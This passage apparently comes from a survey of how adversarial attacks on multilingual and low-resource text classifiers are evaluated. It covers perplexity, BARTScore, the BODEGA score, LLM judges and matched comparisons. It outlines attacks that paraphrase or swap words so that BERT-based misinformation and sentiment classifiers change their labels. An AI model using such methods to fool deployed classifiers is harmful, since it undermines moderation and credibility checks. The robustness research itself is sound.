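The argument is weakest for comparisons between languages. A higher ASR in Kannada than in German could reflect a less robust classifier or noisier replacements, and knowing that both sets of texts are useful for diagnosis doesn't settle which. Speakers of each language would have to judge a sample of its texts, including the originals, before anyone could rank the languages by valid success.

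## Fluency measured by a language model: a multilingual generative attack

Lent's eight speakers could judge only 80 adversarial texts. A language model can score thousands, and the usual score is perplexity. The model goes through a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, perplexity is

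$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3 nats. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so an average loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20, the same as if the model gave 20 tokens equal probability at every step. Low perplexity means the text resembles the model's training data, and evaluators take this as a sign of fluency.

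*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) uses a related score in five languages to decide which adversarial texts count as successes.

### Five languages, none of them low-resource

The victim models are two multilingual classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. One labels Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish as positive or negative. The other labels tweets in those languages and Arabic as positive, neutral or negative. Roth and colleagues left out texts longer than 32 tokens because longer texts are hard to paraphrase well.

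None of the five languages is low-resource. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, puts all five in the best-resourced of three tiers. Arabic has the least web text of the five, with 0.65% of the Common Crawl archive, compared with 4.6% for French and 41% for English. The attack study is therefore useful here for its scoring method, but its success rates don't apply to languages like Tibetan.

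The attack starts from mT5, a multilingual text generator. Roth and colleagues first trained it to paraphrase. They then trained it further, using the victim model's gradients, to write paraphrases that lower the victim model's confidence in the true label. This second stage also rewards similarity to the original text and penalises switching to another language or moving far from the paraphraser from the first stage. For each text, the attack generates 32 candidates, tests them all on the victim model and keeps the best-scoring one that flips the label.

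For comparison, the researchers adapted two English attacks that edit individual tokens. Their mBAE replaces tokens, and mCLARE can also insert or merge them. Like Lent, they removed the language-specific limits on stop words and parts of speech.

### What the validated success rate counts

Roth and colleagues' main result is the validated success rate (VSR), the share of attacked texts that flip the label and also reach a minimum score on three measures:

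| Property | Scorer | Minimum | Basis for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | BERTScore, using a multilingual BERT | 0.6 | Slightly below the 0.65 typical of the paraphraser before adversarial training |
| Fluency | BARTScore, using a multilingual BART | −9 ("tight") or −11 ("loose") | None given |
| Same language | Confidence of a language detector | 0.5 | Chosen "empirically" |

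BARTScore is the log-likelihood of a text under BART, a model that generates one text from another. Scores closer to zero are better. If the score is averaged over tokens, as is usual, a score of $s$ corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{-s}$. The tight threshold would then allow a perplexity of up to about 8,100, and the loose one up to about 60,000. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 250,000 tokens would give any text a score of −12.4, not far below the loose threshold.

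These limits look extremely lenient, but BART may give low scores to ordinary reviews as well. Roth and colleagues don't report scores for the unaltered texts, which would show whether it does. They also don't say what source text they gave BART. If it was the original review, the score measures similarity to the original as well as fluency.

The fluency score does have the advantage that the attack can't have been optimised for it, because the score is not used to train the attack or to choose among its candidates.

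VSR is always at least as high under the loose threshold, since every text that passes −9 also passes −11. Roth and colleagues show the difference only as curves, without giving the numbers. They report that their attack does much better than both baselines when the baselines can make few queries to the classifier. In many cases at least one baseline overtakes it, but only after 512, 1,024 or more queries.

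The printed examples show what can pass. The original review is "I love that it keeps the wine cold."

| Attack | Adversarial text | Fluency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCLARE | I not love that it keeps the wine cold. | −7.11 | 0.96 |
| mBAE | I doubt that it keeps the wine cold. | −7.60 | 0.92 |
| Generative attack | In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold! | −7.63 | 0.82 |

All three texts pass every check, even with the tight threshold, and the ungrammatical one has the best fluency score. The classifier labels all three negative, which is reasonable for the first two, so VSR counts two probably correct classifications as successful attacks.

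### Short German texts and Arabic

The two baselines did worse in German, and Roth and colleagues attribute this partly to its shorter test texts. When a score is an average over tokens, one odd token lowers it more in a short text. Suppose a text scores −7 and replacing one token adds 12 nats of loss. The score falls to −7.4 if the text has 30 tokens and to −9.4 if it has five. A score of −9.4 passes the loose threshold but fails the tight one, so the choice of threshold affects short texts most.

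In one German tweet about an evening of hair dyeing and sport, both baselines changed the smiley ":D" to ":Roman", and the result scored −8.19 for fluency. The generative attack's version has no smiley and breaks off before its last verb, yet it scored better, at −6.58. All three attacks changed the classifier's label from positive to neutral. Neutral may be the correct label for the altered tweets, since they lost the smiley, which was the clearest sign of a positive mood.

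Arabic was hard for every method. Roth and colleagues suggest that its rich inflection and different sentence structure limit what the models can transfer from the other four languages. The models were also trained on less Arabic, since the paraphrase collection had about 6,500 usable Arabic sentences, compared with 85,000 to 158,000 in each of the other languages. The baselines rely on multilingual BERT, which was trained on relatively little Arabic and splits Arabic words inefficiently.

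The fluency threshold may be another reason for the lower VSR in Arabic. If ordinary Arabic tweets are less predictable to BART than English ones, the same threshold rejects more good Arabic texts, and VSR falls even if the attack works equally well. Arabic also appears only in the tweet collection, with about 200 test texts. A fairer threshold would be based on unaltered texts in each language, for example the score that 95% of them reach.

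### Why perplexities from different tokenisers don't compare

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and different models have different tokenisers. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, with a total loss of 60 nats. If one tokeniser splits the sentence into 20 tokens and the other into 40, the perplexities are $e^{60/20}$, or 20.1, and $e^{60/40}$, or 4.5. The sentence appears far more natural under the second model only because the same loss is divided among more tokens.

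This happened in a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, measured the perplexity of six models on existing Bashkir texts. They also calculated bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. Three native speakers then rated between 9 and 23 generated texts from each model.

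| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Speakers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.33 | 0.784 | 1.36 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.49 | 0.844 | 1.68 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.69 | 0.917 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.90 | 0.549 | 2.52 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.29 | 0.462 | 3.28 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.12 | 0.704 | 2.22 |

GPT-2 medium has the best perplexity but the worst ratings. Its tokeniser splits a Bashkir word into 7.8 tokens on average, against 3.8 for YandexGPT. The two scores for GPT-2 medium imply about 1.6 bytes per token, while a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. The model must therefore often be predicting the second byte of a letter, which is easy once it has seen the first.

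Bits per byte ranks the top three models in the same order as the speakers do, but it reverses the speakers' order for the three GPT-2 models. Language choice may explain part of the reversal, since only 27% of the tokens GPT-2 medium generated were Bashkir. A model can predict existing Bashkir text fairly well and still switch to another language when generating text.

Perplexities for the same model can also differ between papers. An earlier study using the same Bashkir corpus reported 3.34 for GPT-2 medium instead of 2.33. Arabov and Khaybullina attribute the difference to the maximum text length and the method of averaging. The method matters because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 1,000 have a mean perplexity of 505, but averaging their losses first gives 100. A few garbled texts can therefore greatly raise an attack's mean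 perplexity.

### Comparing a text with its original

For an attack, the natural comparison is between the adversarial text and its original under the same model. If the original has loss $L$ over $T$ tokens and the adversarial text has loss $L'$ over $T'$ tokens, the ratio of their perplexities is

$$\frac{\text{PPL}'}{\text{PPL}}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{L'}{T'}-\frac{L}{T}\Bigr)$$

A ratio near 1 means that the attack hardly changed how predictable the text is. Using a ratio removes most of the effect of language and topic, because the original and the attacked text share them. It also accounts for originals that were already awkward.

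The ratio can still be misleading when an attack misspells words, because tokenisers break unfamiliar spellings into more pieces. Suppose one misspelling raises the loss of the 60-nat, 20-token sentence to 66 nats and its length to 23 tokens. The new sentence is much less probable, but its perplexity falls from 20.1 to 17.6, a ratio of 0.88, so it appears more fluent than the original.

Dividing the loss by characters or bytes avoids this error. For a text of $B$ bytes,

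$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{B\ln 2}$$

The score no longer depends on the number of tokens. If the sentence has 100 bytes before and after the misspelling, the score worsens from 0.87 to 0.95 bits per byte.

Bytes are still a poor unit for comparing languages. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Khmer needs about 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content. If an English sentence of 100 bytes and its Khmer translation both have a loss of 60 nats, the English scores 0.87 bits per byte and the Khmer 0.22. Counting characters removes the effect of how a script is stored, but languages also differ in how much they express per character.

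Chang and colleagues use the total loss instead and compare models on the same sentences in each language. Evaluators could do the same for a word swap by reporting $L'-L$, the extra loss in nats. Loss per character suits paraphrases better, since a longer sentence usually has a higher total loss even if it is perfectly fluent.

### What perplexity misses

A language model can give a rare word a low probability even when the word is correct, so the name of a local plant can raise perplexity as much as a nonsense word. Human ratings can also fall when a text uses a wider vocabulary. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, gave language models lists of dictionary words to use in their texts. Compared with prompts that contained only example texts, the lists raised a measure of lexical diversity in Vietnamese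 paragraphs from 0.45 to 0.71, but speakers' average fluency rating fell from 4.52 to 3.54 out of 5. Features of the paragraphs other than rare words may also have lowered the ratings.

Dialect causes a similar problem if the model learned mainly from the written standard. Comparing the attacked text's perplexity with the original's helps when both texts are in dialect. But if an attack replaces one dialect word with its standard equivalent, perplexity may fall even though a speaker notices that the word doesn't belong.

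Arabov and Khaybullina note that Russian web pages often mix Russian and Bashkir. A model trained only on Bashkir would penalise such text, and Roth and colleagues' language check might too, because it assumes each text is in one language.

Perplexity also can't detect a change in meaning, and neither could a perfect measure of fluency. In one French review, the writer complains that a new battery is barely better than the old one and calls it disappointing. The generative attack turned this into a fluent sentence saying that the new battery is much better. The new sentence passes all three checks, with a fluency score of −6.74, a similarity of 0.75 and a language confidence of 0.99. The classifier changed its label from negative to positive, which is correct for the new sentence. An ungrammatical version from mBAE has a better fluency score, −4.89, although it is less fluent.

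### Goldfish models as scorers

Many languages have no large model that handles them well. The small single-language Goldfish models that Lent used as victims could score fluency in these languages instead. Chang and colleagues released 1,154 Goldfish models for 350 languages, the largest with 125 million parameters.

Small models can outperform large ones in languages where the large model was trained on little text. BLOOM, for example, was trained on 1.61 terabytes of text, of which only 0.07 megabytes were in Akan, a language with about 8 million native speakers. Chang and colleagues compared the large models with bigram models, which predict each token from the one before it. The bigram models predicted text better than BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter version in 20 of 46 languages, and better than XGLM's 4.5-billion-parameter version in 24 of 102. The small Goldfish models beat the bigrams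 in every language tested and beat all four large models in 98 of 204 languages.

An evaluator also needs to know whether a scorer rates grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. On MultiBLiMP, a multilingual grammaticality test on which guessing gives 50%, Goldfish did so 78.8% of the time on average, slightly more often than the best multilingual model tested, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (78.0%). The test covers only 74 of Goldfish's languages. An error rate of about one in five may be low enough for comparing two attacks over hundreds of texts, but it is too high for accepting or rejecting individual texts.

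Goldfish models are much weaker when trained on less text. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 megabytes produced "a few years of the most of the most of the most". It chose its most probable token at each step, so it would give this nonsense a low perplexity. Grammatical text starts to appear with 100 megabytes of training data, an amount available for 166 of the 350 languages. For the other 184, a low perplexity may show little more than that neighbouring word pieces often occur together.

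Evaluators can test a scorer before using it by damaging 100 ordinary sentences, each with a wrong ending, an unrelated word or a changed word order, and counting how often the scorer gives the original a lower perplexity. If it does so barely more than half the time, the ratio of perplexities will be close to 1 on average for both good and bad attacks. The sentences should not come from the scorer's training data, because a model that has memorised a sentence will assign a low probability to any change to it. Chang and colleagues kept their test sentences out of training for this reason.

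The scorer should also be a different model from the victim. If an evaluator scores fluency with the Goldfish model that was fine-tuned into the classifier, an unusual spelling can confuse the classifier and raise the perplexity for the same reason.

### Counting grammar errors

A more concrete measure is the number of errors a grammar checker finds in the adversarial text minus the number it finds in the original. This measure doesn't depend on a tokeniser, and a person can inspect each reported error. But a checker finds only the errors it has rules for. In the English test described earlier, LanguageTool found about one in four of the wrong verb forms.

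LanguageTool supports roughly thirty languages, including all five in Roth and colleagues' study, so they could have reported its error counts alongside BARTScore. It has many more rules for some languages than for others, and in a language with few rules, a count of zero is weak evidence of good grammar.

Incomplete tools for word structure can cause false alarms. Arabov and Khaybullina cite a rule-based system for Bashkir nouns that recognised 174 of 250 test forms. If all 250 are valid, a checker that treated every unrecognised form as an error would wrongly flag 30% of them. An attack could then appear to introduce errors just by using nouns that the system doesn't recognise.

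Large language models can check for errors in many more languages, but they often miss them. Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS asked over 50 models whether sentences were grammatical in 30 languages, including Dzongkha, which uses the Tibetan script. The best model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of only 0.36, where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means guessing. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad sentences, a model that caught half the bad ones and wrongly flagged one in six good ones would score about 0.35.

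Linguists chose these sentences because they were hard for current models, so the failure rate here overstates the rate on ordinary errors. The mistakes still matter because the models tended to accept ungrammatical sentences, which would make an attack's texts look more grammatical than they are.

### Language models as fluency judges

An evaluator can also ask a large language model to rate fluency directly, for example from 1 to 5. In the Bashkir study, Arabov and Khaybullina compared the average ratings of three open models with those of the three native speakers on 100 generated texts. The rank correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of language, though the last correlation could be due to chance. The speakers agreed well with one another on all three criteria.

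The models' average scores for the six text generators also covered too narrow a range, from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' averages ran from 1.16 to 3.82. On correctness of language, the models rated GPT-2 base slightly above YandexGPT (2.66 against 2.56), but the speakers rated it far below (2.33 against 3.82). Two attacks on the same texts would probably be harder to tell apart, because their outputs differ less than those of a good and a bad text generator.

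Models and people can agree only modestly on fluency, even in a well-resourced language. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, model and human ratings correlated at 0.45 for fluency and 0.77 for preservation of meaning. The low figures for Bashkir may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging fluency as well as the models' limited knowledge of the language.

Correlations also depend on how much the texts vary. In Sinanta and colleagues' study, two speakers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 for Acehnese but only 0.24 for Indonesian. The Indonesian texts had average ratings between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5, so there was little variation to correlate. A judge's correlation is easier to interpret when it is reported with the correlation between speakers and the range of their ratings.

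*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's ratings of 100 samples of language-tutoring text in ten African languages with those of native speakers. Average scores were closer for coherence and naturalness than for linguistic accuracy, but similar averages don't show that GPT-5.2 and the speakers preferred the same texts. The speakers usually gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, whereas an earlier study of GPT-4 in nine languages found that the model's scores tended to be too high, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's ratings therefore won't correct them in general.

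That earlier result comes from *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers. Eight did not check their judges against human or reference labels, and three of those judged texts in low-resource languages. The survey also cites a study of 25 languages in which the judges' consistency averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem.

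A judge may rate fluency more accurately when it sees two texts at once. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on responses in 47 widely used language varieties, rated for fluency, tone and local knowledge. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict (a preference or a tie) in 59% of pairs when it saw both responses and in 42% when it scored them separately. For an attack, the judge could rate the original and adversarial texts side by side, unlabelled and in random order.

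The evidence for this in low-resource languages is weaker. In Bashkir, Mistral-7B came out ahead of YandexGPT in the side-by-side comparisons, but the native speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on human ratings could match human annotators, but few low-resource languages have such ratings. Newer judges may do better, but evaluators still have to test them in the language concerned.

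A lenient judge can greatly inflate a valid success rate. Suppose that 36% of an attack's successful texts are truly fluent, about the share that Lent's speakers found. If a judge accepts 95% of fluent texts and 50% of the others, it accepts 66% overall. When speakers have rated a sample, evaluators can correct for this. If the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of fluent texts and $b$ of the others, then

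$$\text{share truly fluent}=\frac{\text{share accepted}-b}{a-b}$$

With the figures above, this is (0.66 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 36%. The correction is sensitive to errors in $b$. If the sample had given a $b$ of 40% instead of 50%, the estimate would rise to 47%. As the judge gets closer to guessing, $a-b$ shrinks and the correction needs more rated texts.

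## One score or several: the BODEGA score, trade-off curves and matched success rates

Measuring success, similarity and fluency gives an evaluator several numbers for each attack, and attacks often rank differently depending on which number is used. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) multiplies three such numbers to produce the BODEGA score. Other researchers keep the measures separate and either plot one against another or hold one of them fixed.

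### How the BODEGA score works

The BODEGA benchmark has four binary classification tasks: detecting hyperpartisan news articles, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Attackers alter about 400 texts per task.

Evaluators usually set a minimum similarity and count the successes that reach it. Przybyła and colleagues object that there is no easy way to choose this minimum, especially for credibility, where a few swapped words can matter a great deal. They therefore set no minimum, and grade every text that changes the classifier's label by how close it stays to the original:

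$$\text{BODEGA}(x,x')=\text{confusion}\times\text{semantic}\times\text{character}$$

- The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it did not.
- The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one sentence matches another, from 0 to 1. For longer texts, a program splits both versions into sentences, pairs the sentences that are closest by edit distance and averages the BLEURT scores of the pairs.
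- The character score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

In one propaganda sentence of 131 characters, an attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", and the classifier stopped labelling the sentence as propaganda. The edit distance is 6, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If the pair's BLEURT score were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 0.76.

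The attack's overall score is the average over all $N$ texts, with 0 for each failure. If the attack changed $M$ labels, this is the same as

$$\frac{M}{N}\times(\text{average of semantic}\times\text{character over the }M\text{ texts})$$

In the untargeted version, $M$ includes texts that the classifier had already misclassified, as in the Tibetan studies. This matters for propaganda detection, where BERT's F1 score was only 0.64 before any attack. A targeted version avoids this by attacking only non-credible texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

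### What a single figure hides

Suppose attack A changes 90% of the labels and its texts have an average quality (semantic score times character score) of 0.4, which gives it a BODEGA score of 0.36. Attack B changes 50% of the labels at an average quality of 0.8 and scores 0.40. B scores slightly higher, but a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell that A fooled the classifier almost twice as often, with texts half as good.

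Even A's average quality of 0.4 is ambiguous. If every text has a quality of about 0.4, A may produce nothing usable. If half the texts have a quality of 0.8 and the rest have 0, A produces 45 good texts per hundred attempts, nearly as many as B. A quality of 0.4 can also come from a word swap that loses the meaning (0.42 × 0.95) or from a faithful paraphrase in different words (0.95 × 0.42).

The published results contain similar cases. On hyperpartisan news, averaged over four classifiers, BAE had a BODEGA score of 0.36 and the genetic attack 0.38. BAE changed 60% of the labels with a semantic score of 0.61, while the genetic attack changed 81% with a semantic score of 0.48. The genetic attack also needed about three times as many queries. BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't include it in the score.

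Paraphrases get low BODEGA scores because the character score falls with any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. On propaganda sentences, the paraphrasing attack SCPN changed 54% of the labels but had a BODEGA score of only 0.11. Without the character score, it would be about 0.21. Among attacks that swap words or letters, the character score hardly varies (0.87 to 1.00), so differences in their BODEGA scores come almost entirely from the other two parts.

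Multiplying also means that a bad text never scores lower than a failure, which counts as 0. An attack that keeps searching until some garbled text flips the label can therefore raise its score slightly but cannot lower it. A valid success rate, such as the one Roth and colleagues calculate with fluency thresholds, would not count that text.

Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring texts in each task from one pairing of attack and classifier. Of these 80 texts, 66 (82.5%) kept the original meaning or changed it too little to affect the label. The failures came mostly from rumours (eight of 20) and fact checking (five of 20). In one, the attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film", which turns a true claim into a false one. Only one character changed, so the character score is above 0.99. Because these were the best-scoring texts, the share among all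 successful texts is probably below 82.5%.

The researchers suggest weighting the parts differently for each kind of text, and note that this would require a study of which changes people accept. Weights would not help with the film's date, though, unless the semantic score fell.

### The CheckThat! 2024 ranking and the human judgements

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ranked six teams by BODEGA score. It used five tasks (BODEGA's four, plus COVID-19 misinformation in tweets) and three victim models: a BiLSTM (an older kind of neural network), a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier hardened by adversarial training. The final score was the average over the fifteen combinations of task and model.

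The winning team combined several existing attacks, aiming to improve attacks through ensemble learning (*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024). In some combinations, a second attack ran when the first failed to change the label.

The organisers then had people judge 100 successful texts from each team. All came from the fact-checking task with the hardened classifier, because small changes matter most there. Two annotators saw each original and its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the altered version kept the meaning, changed it or no longer made sense. They agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), and a third annotator resolved disagreements.

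In the table, every column after the second refers to fact checking with the hardened classifier. The last column is the share of changed labels multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Final score | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Semantic score | Meaning kept (annotators) | Changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
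| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The annotators' ranking is nearly the reverse of the BODEGA ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between the BODEGA score and the share of texts that kept their meaning. TextTrojaners had the highest BODEGA score in this setting, but only 7% of its texts kept their meaning.

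The semantic score was already wrong before multiplication, so multiplication is not the main cause of the error. The semantic score ranked TextTrojaners (0.84) above MMU_NLP (0.78), even though MMU_NLP's texts kept their meaning 96% of the time. One cause may be how BODEGA scores fact checking, where each text consists of a claim and the evidence for it. BODEGA scores the claim and the evidence separately and averages the results, so an attack that damages the claim (say, 0.64) but leaves the evidence untouched (near 1) still gets about 0.82.

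But the annotators' percentages don't rank the attacks fairly either, because they cover only the attempts that succeeded. SINAI came first with 99% but changed only half of the labels. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz lead on the combined figure in the last column, but with 100 judged texts per team, the gap between them could easily be chance.

The human check covers only one task, so it doesn't prove that BODEGA ranks attacks backwards in general. News articles are repetitive, and in the earlier inspection only one of 20 altered articles had changed substantially in meaning. An altered text can also keep its meaning but look abnormal. SINAI replaced letters with look-alikes, and Przybyła, Wu and colleagues concede that readers may distrust a text with oddly shaped letters. The competition did not measure this directly.

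Another risk is that an attack optimises for the metric that scores it, as the strict version of TextFooler did by using LanguageTool as a filter. *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6* (He, Song and Massey, 2024), the team's own report, explains that the attack used BLEURT to rank replacements for words missing from its synonym dictionary. Even so, Palöri's semantic score was the lowest of the six in the table.

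### Using BODEGA outside English

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) states that the original four data sets are English. It reports BODEGA scores but notes that readers can interpret the three parts separately. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also uses the score. No multilingual edition of the benchmark seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later work is probably *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (2025), which compares attacks in Polish, Czech and English to find out how word endings affect robustness.

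The formula would work in any language, but its semantic part needs a scorer suited to that language. Przybyła and colleagues used BLEURT only on English, so their results don't show that it works for Tibetan or Bangla. If BLEURT gave every altered Tibetan text about 0.7, whether or not the meaning survived, and character scores were near 1, attack A from the example above would score about 0.63 and attack B about 0.35. The ranking would then follow the success rates, and the better quality of B's texts would not affect it.

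Replacing BLEURT with the cosine similarities from the Tibetan studies would have a similar effect, because those cosines are all close to 1. For the three syllable-level attacks on news titles classified by Tibetan-BERT, the published averages give rough BODEGA scores of 0.46 for TSTricker, 0.44 for TSCheater and 0.30 for TSAttacker, using the accuracy drop in place of the share of changed labels. TSTricker would rank first, although the annotators for AdvTS accepted far fewer of its texts than of the other two attacks'.

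The character part needs no language tools, but its values are not comparable across scripts. If a sixty-letter sentence has ten words, replacing one of them with a word that shares no letters gives a score of about 0.90. If the same sixty letters make up five words, as they might in a heavily inflected language, the score is about 0.80. The same number of word swaps therefore lowers the score more when words are longer, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

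The character score also has the same weaknesses as edit distance with Arabic vowel marks and look-alike letters. For scripts with more than one encoding, evaluators should convert both texts to the same one before comparing them. They should also decide how to treat spaces. BODEGA ignores spacing differences that tokenisers introduce, but TurQUaz attacked partly by splitting words with spaces, and annotators found many of the results meaningless.

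Comparing BODEGA scores between languages is therefore riskier than comparing attacks within one language. Within a language, researchers should report the score's three parts and the number of queries alongside the product.

### Trade-off curves

To draw a trade-off curve, the evaluator runs each attack several times, at settings from loose to strict, and plots the success rate against the quality of the texts. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose a single threshold or a formula for combining the measures.

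Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, plotted success against similarity and against perplexity for CLARE, the English attack that Roth and colleagues later adapted as mCLARE. They produced the curves by varying two thresholds that limit which words the attack may use, a minimum probability from the language model and a minimum similarity to the original. Raising either threshold gives better texts but fewer successes. CLARE had the best balance of the attacks they compared.

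Their results on AG News show why such curves are useful. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% of texts with an average similarity of 0.71. A version of TextFooler with an added fluency filter succeeded on only 23.1%, with a similarity of 0.74. Neither attack is better on both measures, so we can't tell from these two points which is stronger. If BERT-Attack still succeeded on, say, 50% of texts after being tightened to an average similarity of 0.74, it would be the stronger attack at that level of similarity.

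Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler gives one more point on such a curve, as does a comparison at a fixed similarity threshold. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) required a similarity of at least 0.95 under the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Against BERT on news topics, TextFooler then succeeded on 16.8% of texts, CLARE on 28.8% and the paper's own attack, R&R, on 54.1%. But this threshold favours R&R, because the score that guides its search penalises any similarity below 0.95. Only results at other thresholds would show how far its lead depends on that choice.

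Text length also affects success rates. On questions that average eight words, the three rates fell to 1.8%, 2.5% and 10.8%. One replaced word is an eighth of such a question, so a threshold of 0.95 lets an attack change very little.

Drawing a trade-off curve requires attacks with adjustable settings and enough computing time to run them repeatedly. Filtering the saved texts from a single run with loose limits takes less computing time, but it underestimates success at strict thresholds, because an attack run under a strict limit would have kept searching for a text that met it.

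Curves can mislead in several ways:

- The average quality at each point covers only the successes. As the settings get stricter, the hard texts drop out and the easy ones remain, so part of the gain in quality comes from the change of texts.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues treat a larger area under the curve as a better trade-off. If two curves cross, the area hides the fact that one attack is better at high similarity and the other at high success.
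- The scorer on the axis may also be the attack's filter. CLARE and TextFooler both filter with USE, and the similarity axis uses USE as well. An attack can therefore move up the curve by exploiting the encoder's blind spots, such as its poor separation of "good" and "bad".

In a low-resource language, the value of a trade-off curve depends on how well its quality measure works in that language. If no encoder passes the synonym and antonym checks described for Arabic, an evaluator can plot success rate against the share of letters changed. This needs no language tools, but it shows only how much an attack has to alter to succeed. A fluency axis needs a language model tested in that language. With test sets as small as Lent's, small gaps between two curves mean little.

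### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

When attacks have the same success rate, they can be compared on text quality alone. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, tuned every attack to the same levels of success and then compared the texts on similarity, fluency and label preservation. They chose modest success rates so that human judges could make sense of the texts.

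Their own attack is a text generator trained to rewrite Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens so that they fool a sentiment classifier. They first compared five versions, tuned to leave the classifier's accuracy at roughly 70% to 80%. Two versions had almost equal success, leaving accuracy at 75.6% and 77.4%, but the sentiment agreed with the original in 12% of texts from one and 68% from the other. The better version added a training target that discouraged extreme changes of sentiment, word vectors that separate antonyms, and a mechanism for copying words from the original.

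Attacks with the same overall success rate can differ in how often they succeed on each label. The simplest version left accuracy at 99.8% on positive reviews and 28.4% on negative ones, so almost all its successes were on negative reviews. Evaluators should therefore match success rates for each label, or at least report them by label.

The choice of success level can also change which attack ranks higher. If two trade-off curves cross at 40% success, the attack with the better texts at 20% will have the worse texts at 60%. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator weakens a strong attack. Limiting it to fewer changed words will usually improve its texts, while keeping a random half of its successes leaves their average quality the same.

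Two attacks with equal success rates may also have succeeded on different texts, and one may have succeeded mostly on easy texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their human evaluation by sampling 300 news texts on which both CLARE and TextFooler had succeeded. Judges compared the two altered versions of each text, with five responses per pair, or 1,500 for each question. But this sampling excludes texts on which only one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on half the texts independently, only a quarter remain.

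*LBA* (2026) instead compares attacks at fixed query budgets, so that each does the same amount of searching. It reports the perturbation rate, similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors separately, and uses GPT-4o to estimate how many texts still fit their original label. In a low-resource language, speakers would first have to check GPT-4o's labels on a sample.

### How many human judgements a matched comparison needs

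A comparison at equal success rates suits languages without a reliable semantic scorer, because speakers can judge the texts directly. The difficulty is finding enough texts and enough speakers. If the true shares of texts that keep their label are $p_1$ and $p_2$ for two attacks, the number of judged texts needed from each attack is approximately

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

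The 7.84 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator needs about 80 texts per attack to distinguish 80% from 60%, and about 290 per attack to distinguish 80% from 70%. If three speakers judge each text, comparing two attacks at 290 texts each takes about 1,740 judgements.

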